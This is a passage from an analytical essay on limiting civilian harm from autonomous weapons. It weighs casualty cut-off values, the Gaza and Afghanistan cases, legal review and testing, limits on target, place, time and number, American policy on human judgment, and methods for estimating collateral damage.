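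The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, who picked targets in the 2003 Iraq war and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, partly agreed. He said the military almost never compared predicted deaths with actual ones, so the limit rested on unchecked predictions. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. No cut-off value could have stopped the general who approved the strike, because he did not know the civilians were there.

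Others wanted the number restored. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, said civilian deaths fell when commanders set low values. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that without a number, officers never have to discuss how many deaths they would accept. Both could be right even if the estimates were poor, because pilots and planners can also infer from a low number what their commander expects. But Woods offered no study that separates the effect of the number from the effect of the fighting, and commanders tend to raise limits when they are about to attack a city.

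### Israel's limits in Gaza

Israel relaxed its limits on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, in which gunmen killed up to 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reported a New York Times investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. The Israeli military had four risk levels, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often worked at the lowest level and rarely went as high as ten. From 1 p.m. on 7 October, mid-ranking officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike.

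That figure was lower than the American limit of 30 in 2003, so it cannot by itself explain the scale of the killing. The Israeli order also covered the lowest-ranking fighters, whom officers could now bomb at home among their families and neighbours. The air force fired nearly 30,000 munitions in seven weeks. Senior commanders approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians. In October 2023 Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many such strikes as in any comparable period in its records.

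On the night of 8 October, the high command added a daily limit of 500 civilians endangered by all strikes in Gaza, enough for 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. Military officials described this as a cap on the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the West Point military academy, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. Two days later the high command removed the limit, and officers could approve as many strikes as they thought lawful. From November it tightened some rules and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger to hit low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

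Israel acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It called the war unprecedented and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. A senior officer told the newspaper the military had believed the country's existence was under threat. These reasons bear on proportionality, because a more dangerous enemy makes each target more valuable. They do less to justify a standing permission to risk 20 civilians for a low-ranking fighter, because the law requires a separate judgement about each attack.

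### Limits for a strike and for an operation

A limit on expected deaths per strike can still allow many deaths if there are many strikes. Suppose the drones in the launcher example make 40 strikes, because some launchers take more than one and some strikes hit the wrong truck. Each strike has 0.5 expected deaths, which would be the average if one strike in four killed both people in a civilian truck and the others killed nobody. Every strike is well under a limit of 5, but the total is 40 × 0.5 = 20 expected deaths, the top of the range in which the liaison officers thought the town would break with the army.

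The commander's limit of 8 deaths for the operation stops the force much earlier, after only 16 strikes at 0.5 expected deaths each. If he cuts the expected deaths per strike to 0.2, he can make all 40 strikes, since 40 × 0.2 is also 8. The limit therefore gives him a strong reason to reduce the expected deaths from each strike, for instance by having drones take a second look or attack only on empty stretches of road. The per-strike limit of 5 gave him no such reason, because 0.5 was already far below it.

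An expected total of 8 deaths is only an average. If each mistaken strike again kills two people, and the mistakes are independent, both plans (16 strikes at 0.5 and 40 at 0.2) have about a one-in-five chance of killing 12 or more. The chance is probably higher for drones that run the same software, because they tend to make the same errors. The commander therefore has to set his limit well below the number of deaths he thinks would ruin the campaign, and count actual deaths against it as they happen.

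Limits on a whole operation also have faults. Strikes on the first targets found can use up the allowance and leave nothing for a more important launcher found later, so a sensible commander keeps part of it in reserve. Drones that are out of contact with each other also can't keep a common tally. The commander could instead give each of eight drones an allowance of one expected death, enough for two strikes at 0.5 each, but the share of any drone that found no launchers would go unused. He still needs the per-strike limit, because one attack on a crowded street could otherwise use up the whole allowance.

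### McChrystal's directive of 2009

The published parts of McChrystal's 2009 directive set no numerical limit on civilian harm. He restricted air strikes on residential compounds and told commanders to weigh the gain from any air strike against the harm of civilian deaths. The directive also covered artillery and mortars. McChrystal admitted that restraint would put his troops at risk, but argued that excessive force would create "far greater risks" by alienating the population. His headquarters called this approach courageous restraint, and a British general proposed a medal for it.

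Felter and Shapiro report that civilian casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28 per cent in the following year, and deaths from air attacks by more than a third. ISAF had killed or wounded about one civilian for every 25 combat incidents before the directive, and the rate halved afterwards, so less fighting does not explain the change. But the decline began in late May, before McChrystal had taken command, so his written order cannot account for all of it. Felter also helped to run the policy, as head of ISAF's counterinsurgency advisory team.

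Total civilian deaths nevertheless rose, because the Taliban caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro concede that the limits on firepower also protected Taliban fighters and probably contributed to the increase, but they don't estimate how many of the additional deaths resulted from the limits. For a commander who cares about civilians, this is a more serious objection to the limits than the paperwork they require.

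More coalition soldiers died as well. The website iCasualties counted about 520 deaths in 2009 and about 710 in 2010. Over the same period the United States sent tens of thousands of extra troops, many of them to Taliban-held districts, so these totals cannot show whether restraint led to more deaths. Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the American military, found that ISAF's changes from 2009 on reduced civilian harm "with no apparent cost to mission effectiveness". Some platoons may still have been worse off in ways that such an analysis doesn't capture.

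Many soldiers were sure the directive put them in greater danger. An American officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon of Army Rangers that came under fire from a two-storey compound. One man was seriously wounded, and the platoon's weapons could not penetrate the walls. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but its superiors refused and ordered it back to base. A British sergeant in Helmand complained that "we have got people shooting us and we are not allowed to shoot back", although the directive never took away the right of self-defence.

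Part of the trouble came from officers between the general and the platoon, who tightened the rules as they passed them down. An officer who fears an inquiry has a strong reason to make a rule stricter than his general intended. When Petraeus took over in July 2010, he kept the emphasis on civilian lives but made protecting troops an equal moral duty and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions of their own. An autonomous force could also end up with rules that are too strict if each headquarters lowered the harm limit to add its own safety margin, until the drones could attack almost nothing.

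### The case for looser rules

Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, thinks that restrictions of this kind lose wars. *READ: Hegseth’s Speech to Generals and Admirals*, a transcript in Air & Space Forces Magazine, records him telling an assembly of generals and admirals in September 2025 that he would "untie the hands of our warfighters" and give them "common sense, maximum lethality, and authority". He said that a culture that punishes every mistake produces officers who "execute not to lose instead of to win". He cited the 1991 Gulf War as a model because it had a limited mission, overwhelming force and a clear end. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) records his promise on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on the school in Minab, that the war with Iran would have "no stupid rules of engagement" and "no nation-building quagmire".

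Hegseth has a point about the campaign aim. McChrystal wrote his rules for an army that had to win over Afghan villagers, and an army that only wants to destroy a navy and leave needs less from the people nearby. Even Just Security, which attacks his speech as legally wrong, accepts that a government fighting a war of attrition against a strong opponent may reasonably loosen its rules. Critics of strict limits also argue that hesitation gets soldiers killed in a large war, though War on the Rocks summarises their case and rejects it.

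Other officers argue that looser rules can save civilians by shortening a war. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) quotes General Stephen Townsend, who said in 2017 that "the best way…to put an end to this human suffering" was to win quickly in Mosul and Raqqa. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

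Whether speed saves lives depends on numbers that these officers did not give. In the launcher example, suppose the looser plan, with its 20 expected deaths, kills 12 more civilians than the plan that keeps to 8 but finishes a week sooner. If the enemy's rockets kill one civilian a day, finishing sooner saves 7 people, and the looser plan is worse. If they kill two a day, it saves 14, and the looser plan is slightly better, unless the town blames the army more for the 20 people it kills than for those the rockets kill. A commander who makes Townsend's argument should be able to say how many days he expects to gain and how many people the enemy is killing each day.

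The law applies regardless of arguments about speed or aims. Hegseth did not say in either speech which rules he considered stupid, so it is unclear whether he objected only to policy limits like McChrystal's or also to legal duties. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes the remarks as worrying because Hegseth had already weakened the posts and procedures meant to ensure that American forces obey the laws of war. He has also told Congress that the military will soon have a command for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. His complaint about officers who hesitate out of fear for their careers does not apply to drones, so it gives no reason to loosen the limits on them.

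### Whether soldiers must accept risk for civilians

The complaints about McChrystal's directive reflect an old moral dispute over how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that they must accept some additional danger. He used an example from a British soldier's memoir, in which soldiers attacked French cellars where families or Germans might be hiding. Shouting a warning first gives a family the chance to come out, but it also gives any Germans the chance to shoot first. Walzer held that the soldiers had to shout because they were bringing danger into the house, and having no wish to kill the family was not enough. He allowed soldiers to stop where further risk would almost certainly doom the mission.

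Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, rejected this in a 2005 article on the ethics of fighting terrorism. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state needs a very good reason to endanger his life. If the state controls the territory, it must protect the civilians there even at some risk to its soldiers. Where it does not, its duty to its soldiers comes before its duty to the terrorists' neighbours. It must still try to limit harm to those neighbours, but need not risk its soldiers' lives to do so. In Kasher and Yadlin's view, the terrorists who operate among them bear the responsibility for the danger.

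Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that an army should take as much care around foreign civilians as it would around its own citizens. Kasher and Yadlin think nationality changes what a soldier owes a bystander, because a state has special duties to its own people. Those duties plausibly justify spending more on its own citizens' welfare and schooling, but they don't entitle it to shift a deadly risk from its soldiers onto foreign civilians.

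### When only machines are at risk

Most of this dispute disappears for an autonomous force. Kasher and Yadlin rank soldiers above foreign civilians because soldiers are citizens with lives to lose, and a drone is neither a citizen nor alive. Suppose each drone makes a low second pass over a truck before attacking, which cuts expected civilian deaths from 0.5 to 0.2 per strike. Over 40 strikes, the second pass would spare an expected 12 civilians but let enemy gunners shoot down four drones. Walzer and his opponents should both accept that exchange, though they would argue about it if each aircraft carried a pilot.

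The dispute can also arise indirectly, when a delay to spare civilians leaves soldiers exposed to attack. If the second pass means the launchers are destroyed two days later, and their rockets kill three soldiers a day on the supply road, the army has lost six soldiers to spare those 12 civilians. Commanders will be tempted to describe every delay in this way. They should have to show that particular troops are in danger during the delay, because the general claim that a faster war saves soldiers would justify almost any strike.

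Commanders may also strike more often when strikes are cheap and don't endanger their own forces. The American scholars John Kaag and Sarah Kreps describe drones as a moral hazard, meaning that people are more willing to take a risky action when others bear the consequences. The Gaza campaign is consistent with this, since Israeli aircrews faced little danger from Hamas and their targets came to include the lowest-ranking fighters. But the shock of 7 October could explain the wider targeting just as well.

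Gersten's history of the Predator supports the opposite view. Because no pilot was in danger and the drone could circle for hours, lawyers and senior officers could watch the video and argue about who was in it. He disliked the result, but it meant more scrutiny. A fast autonomous force out of contact would lose much of that benefit, but it would still be cheap and put no pilots at risk. The experiments and strike records discussed here don't establish how much more often commanders would use such a force.

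A limit on expected civilian deaths across the whole operation partly guards against the extra strikes that low cost encourages, because it counts the deaths they add. If the commander in the launcher example doubles his 40 careful strikes to 80, each still has only 0.2 expected deaths, but the total rises to 16 and exceeds his limit of 8. For each kind of target, he can also ask whether he would have risked a crew to destroy it. If he would not because the target hardly matters, destroying it brings little military advantage, and proportionality allows correspondingly few civilian deaths.

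## Deciding where, when and against what autonomous weapons may be used

The commander in the launcher example has a limit of 8 expected deaths for his operation. He still has to decide whether his drones may hunt trucks around a town at all and, if so, which trucks, on which roads and at what hours. Before the drones reach him, lawyers should have checked that they are lawful, and engineers should have tested them for this kind of work.

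### Legal review

The First Additional Protocol requires its members to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon mainly need to know whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. If its users can't do both, the weapon is unlawful everywhere.

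The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, is especially worried about software that keeps learning after launch. Its March 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that such software may make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, because the user can no longer predict what it will attack. Banning such software would protect truck drivers from a drone that had learned in flight to treat loads of pipe as rockets. But it would also prevent drones from adapting when the enemy changed its camouflage.

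Reviewers can approve a weapon for one use and refuse it for another, such as allowing it at sea but not near towns. A review therefore depends on how well it describes the intended use. This matters more now that the Pentagon wants quicker reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish each review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Some details may have changed since, because Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The ban on repeat reviews is reasonable if officials define "the same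 use" narrowly, because a gun that is safe at a remote desert base may not be safe beside a civilian airport.

### Testing for the intended use

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises its requirements. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get operator input. If its software changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check it again. For weapons that need senior review, top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this if there is an urgent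 military need.

In the launcher example, a test on an empty range with 20 launchers and a few bare trucks would show little about how the drones would behave around the town. Testers would need local truck models with ordinary loads under tarpaulins, at dusk and in the rain. They would also need a team trying to fool the drones, because an enemy could strap pipes to civilian trucks so that the army would kill the drivers. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, because the United States could lose its bases and overflight rights if the weapons harmed civilians or allies (Gallego, 2026).

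Soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon to be tested. If the enemy's rockets kill three soldiers a day on the supply road, 90 could die during a 30-day test, or fewer if piloted drones can destroy some of the launchers in the meantime. In the Pentagon's AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of software that sorts supply requests, but for a weapon that chooses its own targets, someone should compare the deaths from waiting with the deaths that an undetected fault could cause. The strategy does not include that comparison.

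The strategy also calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. That schedule would leave little time for the retesting that the directive requires if it were applied to the software in a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading commercial model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used this way, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such models were "simply not reliable enough".

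### Limits on targets, place, time and number

A weapon that passes its tests will still make some errors, so the commander limits where those errors can occur and how many people they can harm.

The commander can start with the description of the target. Armies mostly use autonomous weapons against incoming missiles, radars and warships, which are military by their nature and have few civilian lookalikes. An ordinary truck or house becomes a military target only through its use or intended use, which a sensor may not be able to detect. In the launcher example, the commander could allow attacks only on a truck that a drone has just seen fire a rocket. This would spare nearly all the drivers whose loads merely look suspicious. However, every launcher, including those hidden under tarpaulins, could fire before the weapon was allowed to attack it.

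Targeting people is harder still, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded seconds before a strike. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. An army that accepted this ban could not use these weapons against infantry, who are the targets in much of the fighting in Ukraine. The ban would not protect everyone, since a drone that attacks a truck can also kill the people in it.

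Limits on place reduce both misidentification and collateral damage. Suppose 12 of the 20 launchers are in the hills, along with 300 of the 2,000 civilian trucks. If the commander confines his drones to the hills, he takes 85 per cent of the civilian trucks out of danger but cannot use the drones against the other eight launchers. The enemy may notice and move the 12 in the hills closer to the town. The commander would then need piloted drones or ground troops to deal with the launchers outside the hills, or he would have to accept some rocket fire. A boundary also works only if the drones can determine their position, which is difficult when the enemy jams satellite navigation.

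A time limit guards against outdated information. During the town's night curfew, for example, most drivers are at home, so a drone that attacks the wrong truck will probably hit an empty one. By six in the morning the roads are full. The commander could launch the drones at two and have them disarm themselves by half past four, but he would lose one of their main advantages, the ability to wait for hours until a launcher comes out of hiding.

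Limiting the number of attacks is useful even when the tests were wrong. If the force may attack only four trucks before a person examines the results, misidentification can kill at most eight people in those trucks, even if every drone has the same fault. Bystanders could add to the total. The simplest way to enforce the limit is to launch only four drones that can each attack once, which requires no radio contact. The drawback is that if ten launchers then gather to fire together, six will escape.

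The commander can relax one limit if he tightens another. In a desert with no civilian traffic, he could let the drones attack any truck, while near the town even a very precise description of the target may not be enough to protect civilians.

### The field near Bakhmut and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A 2024 Ukrainian test shows how much depends on where autonomous weapons are used and against what. Ten autonomous drones were sent into a field near the eastern city of Bakhmut, where they killed at least two Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls this probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people. He quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

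A manufacturer has reasons to exaggerate, and his account doesn't explain how the drones distinguished soldiers from anyone else. If everything in the selected area was going to die, civilians' safety depended mostly on the people who chose the field. They could protect farmers by choosing a field with no farmers in it, but that wouldn't protect a wounded or surrendering soldier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentions no civilian deaths, but one test can't show how often such an attack would go wrong.

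On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account of what guided it comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider both summarise. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others of its type, the Molniya. They found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars and held unencrypted images of the terrain. They said that code they found showed which kinds of object the drone should recognise and attack.

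They concluded from this that the drone's software was supposed to pick the final target by itself near the petrol station. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building near the station and blew up before it reached them.

The evidence for an autonomous attack is good, but outsiders have confirmed only part of it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, while denying that it sells them in Russia. This identifies the hardware but does not show what it was doing. A drone without an antenna could also follow stored images to a fixed point without choosing anything, so the claim that this one selected its own target depends mainly on code interpreted by experts from Ukraine, a party to the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed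 the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article.

A rule limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature would have kept the drone away from the propane tanks, as would a rule against using autonomous weapons in cities. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military target if an army relies on it for fuel. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports that this one supplied the Ukrainian army. A time limit would have helped only if the area had been empty at some hour. A limit on the number of attacks would have made no difference, because a single explosion killed all three people.

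Better testing might have exposed the drone's trouble with buildings. But if the drone had flown round the building, it would have exploded among propane tanks, possibly with worse results. A warhead that armed only after the software recognised an approved target might have reduced the harm from the crash, but it would not have made the petrol station safer to attack. These measures would also help only if the army wanted to spare civilians. If the Russian operators meant to blow up a civilian petrol station, they had no reason to adopt any of them.

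Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea.

### American policy on human judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every attack, though many people read it that way. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and must judge that the use complies with the law and the rules of engagement. A 2018 government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. The commander in the launcher example could therefore meet the requirement before launch, by studying the area and setting sensible limits.

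The public record strongly suggests that the requirement survived Hegseth's January 2026 memo on AI strategy, though it can't settle the question entirely because the memo has a classified annex. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed in March that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement, but the memo's public text mentions neither the directive nor human judgment. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as being in force in late March and again in April. By law, the defence secretary must also notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days.

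Human Rights Watch has a better case if it is arguing that the memo weakened the requirement in practice. Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, which appears to include much of the directive. He also ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo and to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. That clause would stop suppliers from imposing limits stricter than the law, so the Pentagon would have to set any such limits itself.

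President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue an update. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. News searches late in 2026 found no updated directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity, so the 2023 version is the latest one known.

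Other documents point towards more autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, quotes a passage from the new text that says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That assurance goes further than the directive, but it is not binding.

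Some members of Congress want to put the safeguards into law, where a defence secretary could not waive them. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Coons and Reed (2026), would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved such rules but that their passage through the full Congress was uncertain. The House committee's shorter version would leave more to the Pentagon by telling it to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind.

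### How much to leave to the commander

The ICRC wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons because a commander who launches one doesn't choose or know the exact target or moment of attack. The commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is possible only if there are few possible outcomes. The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and allow the rest only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit their targets, duration, area and scale, and require effective human supervision.

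Under these rules the launcher operation would be illegal, even in the hills, because 300 civilian trucks are there. The commander would have to have people choose the targets, and the enemy could jam their radio links. The ICRC points out that most autonomous weapons already operate where there are no civilians, and that almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. This is evidence that armies can accept such limits for ship defences and similar systems, but not that they could do without autonomous weapons in a war like Ukraine's, where jamming is common and the targets move.

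In *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that commanders should set most limits on the use of autonomous weapons to fit the particular mission, though he accepts some general restrictions on targets and situations. He argues that people are always in control of an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He finds that Directive 3000.09 has detailed rules for developing these weapons but few for using them. To fill this gap, he proposes training and certifying mission planners and having commanders work through a checklist before launch. He also warns against reserving launch decisions for officers who are too senior.

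Deveraux is right that a commander who knows the roads around a town can set better limits than a treaty can. But his definition of control is too broad. It covers the Zaporizhzhia drone, because people designed it, gave it a mission and chose where it would operate, even though they had no good reason to believe that the attack would spare civilians. A checklist helps only if certain answers rule out the mission.

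His plan also needs an organisation to run the training and set the standards, and he suggests an army artillery or aviation school. Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes its purpose as building and providing autonomous systems. The command could also run the training, though an organisation that has to deliver weapons quickly may not be the best judge of when to withhold them.

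Defenders of the existing directive see less need for new rules. Gallego says its procedures keep weapons within a set area and ensure that people can stop them, and he worries mainly that a hasty revision will weaken those procedures. Tan thinks the directive's definitions need only an update. The American government has also argued, in another 2018 paper, that automated targeting can hit military objects more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That is plausible for a weapon that recognises a radar better than a tired pilot does, but it doesn't support using the same weapon among objects it can't tell apart.

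The directive does much to ensure that a weapon does what its commander intends, but it sets few limits on what the commander may intend. A well-tested drone that attacks a petrol station exactly as ordered has met the directive's requirement to stay within the intended time and area. Only the law and the rules of engagement could have prevented the order. A commander whose campaign depends on civilians would therefore do well to start from the ICRC's limits on targets and place, even without a treaty. In the launcher example, he might still send autonomous drones into the hills, but he should have to explain why piloted ones would not do.

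No treaty will soon settle where, when and against what autonomous weapons may be used. Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon, ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and decisions under the convention require consensus.

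## Estimating civilian harm before release

The commander in the launcher example has decided which roads his drones may search and at what hours, and he will accept 8 expected civilian deaths over the whole operation. His staff must now estimate how many civilians the drones will kill. American forces have a detailed method for estimating collateral damage, but it covers only people and property near a real military target. Here it would leave out two-thirds of the expected civilian deaths.

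### The American method

American analysts estimate collateral damage in up to five levels, under the same Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that governed the cut-off value. They start with the target's location and function, recent images, the no-strike list (a record of protected places such as schools and hospitals) and tables of how far away each weapon can hurt people or damage buildings. These distances come from computer models and weapons tests, and allow for a bomb landing slightly off its aim point. If the analysts find nothing civilian within that distance at one level, they can stop there.

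At the first level, they draw a circle around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of a broad class of weapons, and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. At the second, they consider the target's size and whether guided weapons would keep the damage away from those objects. At the third, they compare particular bombs and missiles, each with its own circle. At the fourth, they adjust how the weapon arrives. A delayed fuse can make a bomb explode underground, a different direction of approach can send fragments away from a house, and a solid building may shield the one behind it.

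Analysts estimate casualties at the fifth level, which they reach only if civilians would still be in danger. They multiply the number of people likely to be in the affected area by the share the weapon would probably kill or injure. Suppose a launcher stands beside a 400-square-metre warehouse that has one worker per 100 square metres by day and is empty at night. If the blast reaches half the building and harms half the people in that part, the estimate is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 casualty for a daytime strike and zero for a night strike.

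An officer with ordinary strike authority can approve a strike that passes at the first four levels. At the fifth, the operation's limit determines whether someone more senior must decide. Whoever approves the strike must still judge whether it is proportionate and whether a safer option exists.

A pilot may have to make the same judgement in minutes. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was escorting an American convoy with two F-16s when the convoy came under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. He recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but his 500-pound bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings too. The enemy fire was doing little damage, so he held back. A gunship with more suitable weapons destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later.

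The American method works best for a building whose position the analysts know. Nobody knows beforehand where an autonomous drone will find a launcher, so the commander's staff must estimate the harm across all the places it might attack. They could pick 100 points at random along the permitted roads and make an estimate for each. Suppose a strike would kill no civilians at 80 of the points, one at each of 15 others, and seven at each of the last five, which include a market and a bus stop. The average is (15 × 1 + 5 × 7) ÷ 100 = 0.5 civilian deaths per strike. If the staff put those five places off limits, so that a drone has to wait for the launcher to move on, the average falls to 15 ÷ 95, or about 0.16.

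The commander also used 0.5 deaths per strike when he set his limit, but that figure had to cover every death, including those of people in trucks the drones attacked by mistake. The new figure covers only bystanders.

### What the estimate leaves out

Analysts must confirm that a target is military before they estimate the harm to people nearby, and they then treat that confirmation as certain. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a supposed barracks is a school, and that a strike on the school would kill 100 pupils. This risk should add ten to the expected number of deaths, but the American casualty estimate leaves it out.

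The estimate also leaves out civilians whose presence nobody can predict, such as people in passing cars or on a bus that stops outside a targeted warehouse a minute before the missile arrives. Someone watching the target may notice the bus and call off the attack, but a drone out of contact can do so only if its software recognises a bus and is programmed to hold fire. The method also doesn't predict the effect of explosives hidden in a building, like those the American bomb set off in Mosul.

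Damage to water, power and hospitals can kill people long after a strike. Suppose a drone destroys a launcher beside an electricity substation when nobody is near. The casualty estimate is zero, but if the blast damages the substation, the town's water pumps and hospital may lose power. The ICRC argues that attackers must count foreseeable harm of this kind, while American military lawyers leave out harm that they consider too remote. The campaign suffers whichever view is applied, because residents without clean water will blame whoever cut it off.

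### Misidentification in American operations

In a report published by CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, Larry Lewis found that misidentification accounted for about half of all civilian casualties from American attacks in Afghanistan. Collateral damage estimates assume that the target has been correctly identified, so if the same share applied in another war, even a perfect estimate would predict only about half the casualties.

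One of his cases took place in Kunar province on 15 May 2011. Insurgents had attacked an observation post every day for a week. Soldiers there saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over his back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men preparing another attack. They were girls aged 6 to 17 who were cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and holding it in their headscarves. The Americans attacked, killing one girl and wounding four.

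In Uruzgan province the year before, a Predator crew watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours and reported them to American troops as a threat. Image analysts elsewhere told the crew that there were children in the group. The analysts had no direct link to the troops, who never heard about the children. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear.

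Lewis concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot would not solve the problem, since people approved all of these. He would do more of the work before an operation, when analysts have time to learn what ordinary life in a place looks like. Soldiers who knew that girls cut grass on that ridge might have looked again. This is a strong argument against relying on the final approval alone. It gives little reason to remove that approval, since in Uruzgan a person did notice the mistake, though only after 23 people had been killed.

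He also argues that following the laws of war is "necessary but not sufficient". In his view these attacks were not war crimes, because the term legally covers only intentional acts and serious negligence. Soldiers can therefore obey every rule and still kill girls cutting grass. He compares this with a study in which early self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. The cars followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate bad human drivers. The crash figure may no longer describe the best self-driving cars, but an army can still test its weapons by counting civilian deaths as well as violations of the law.

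The one-half share comes from the war in Afghanistan, where the insurgents wore no uniforms. Lewis notes that soldiers were easier to tell from civilians during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when most Iraqi units wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas. Launchers disguised as ordinary trucks present a problem more like the one in Afghanistan.

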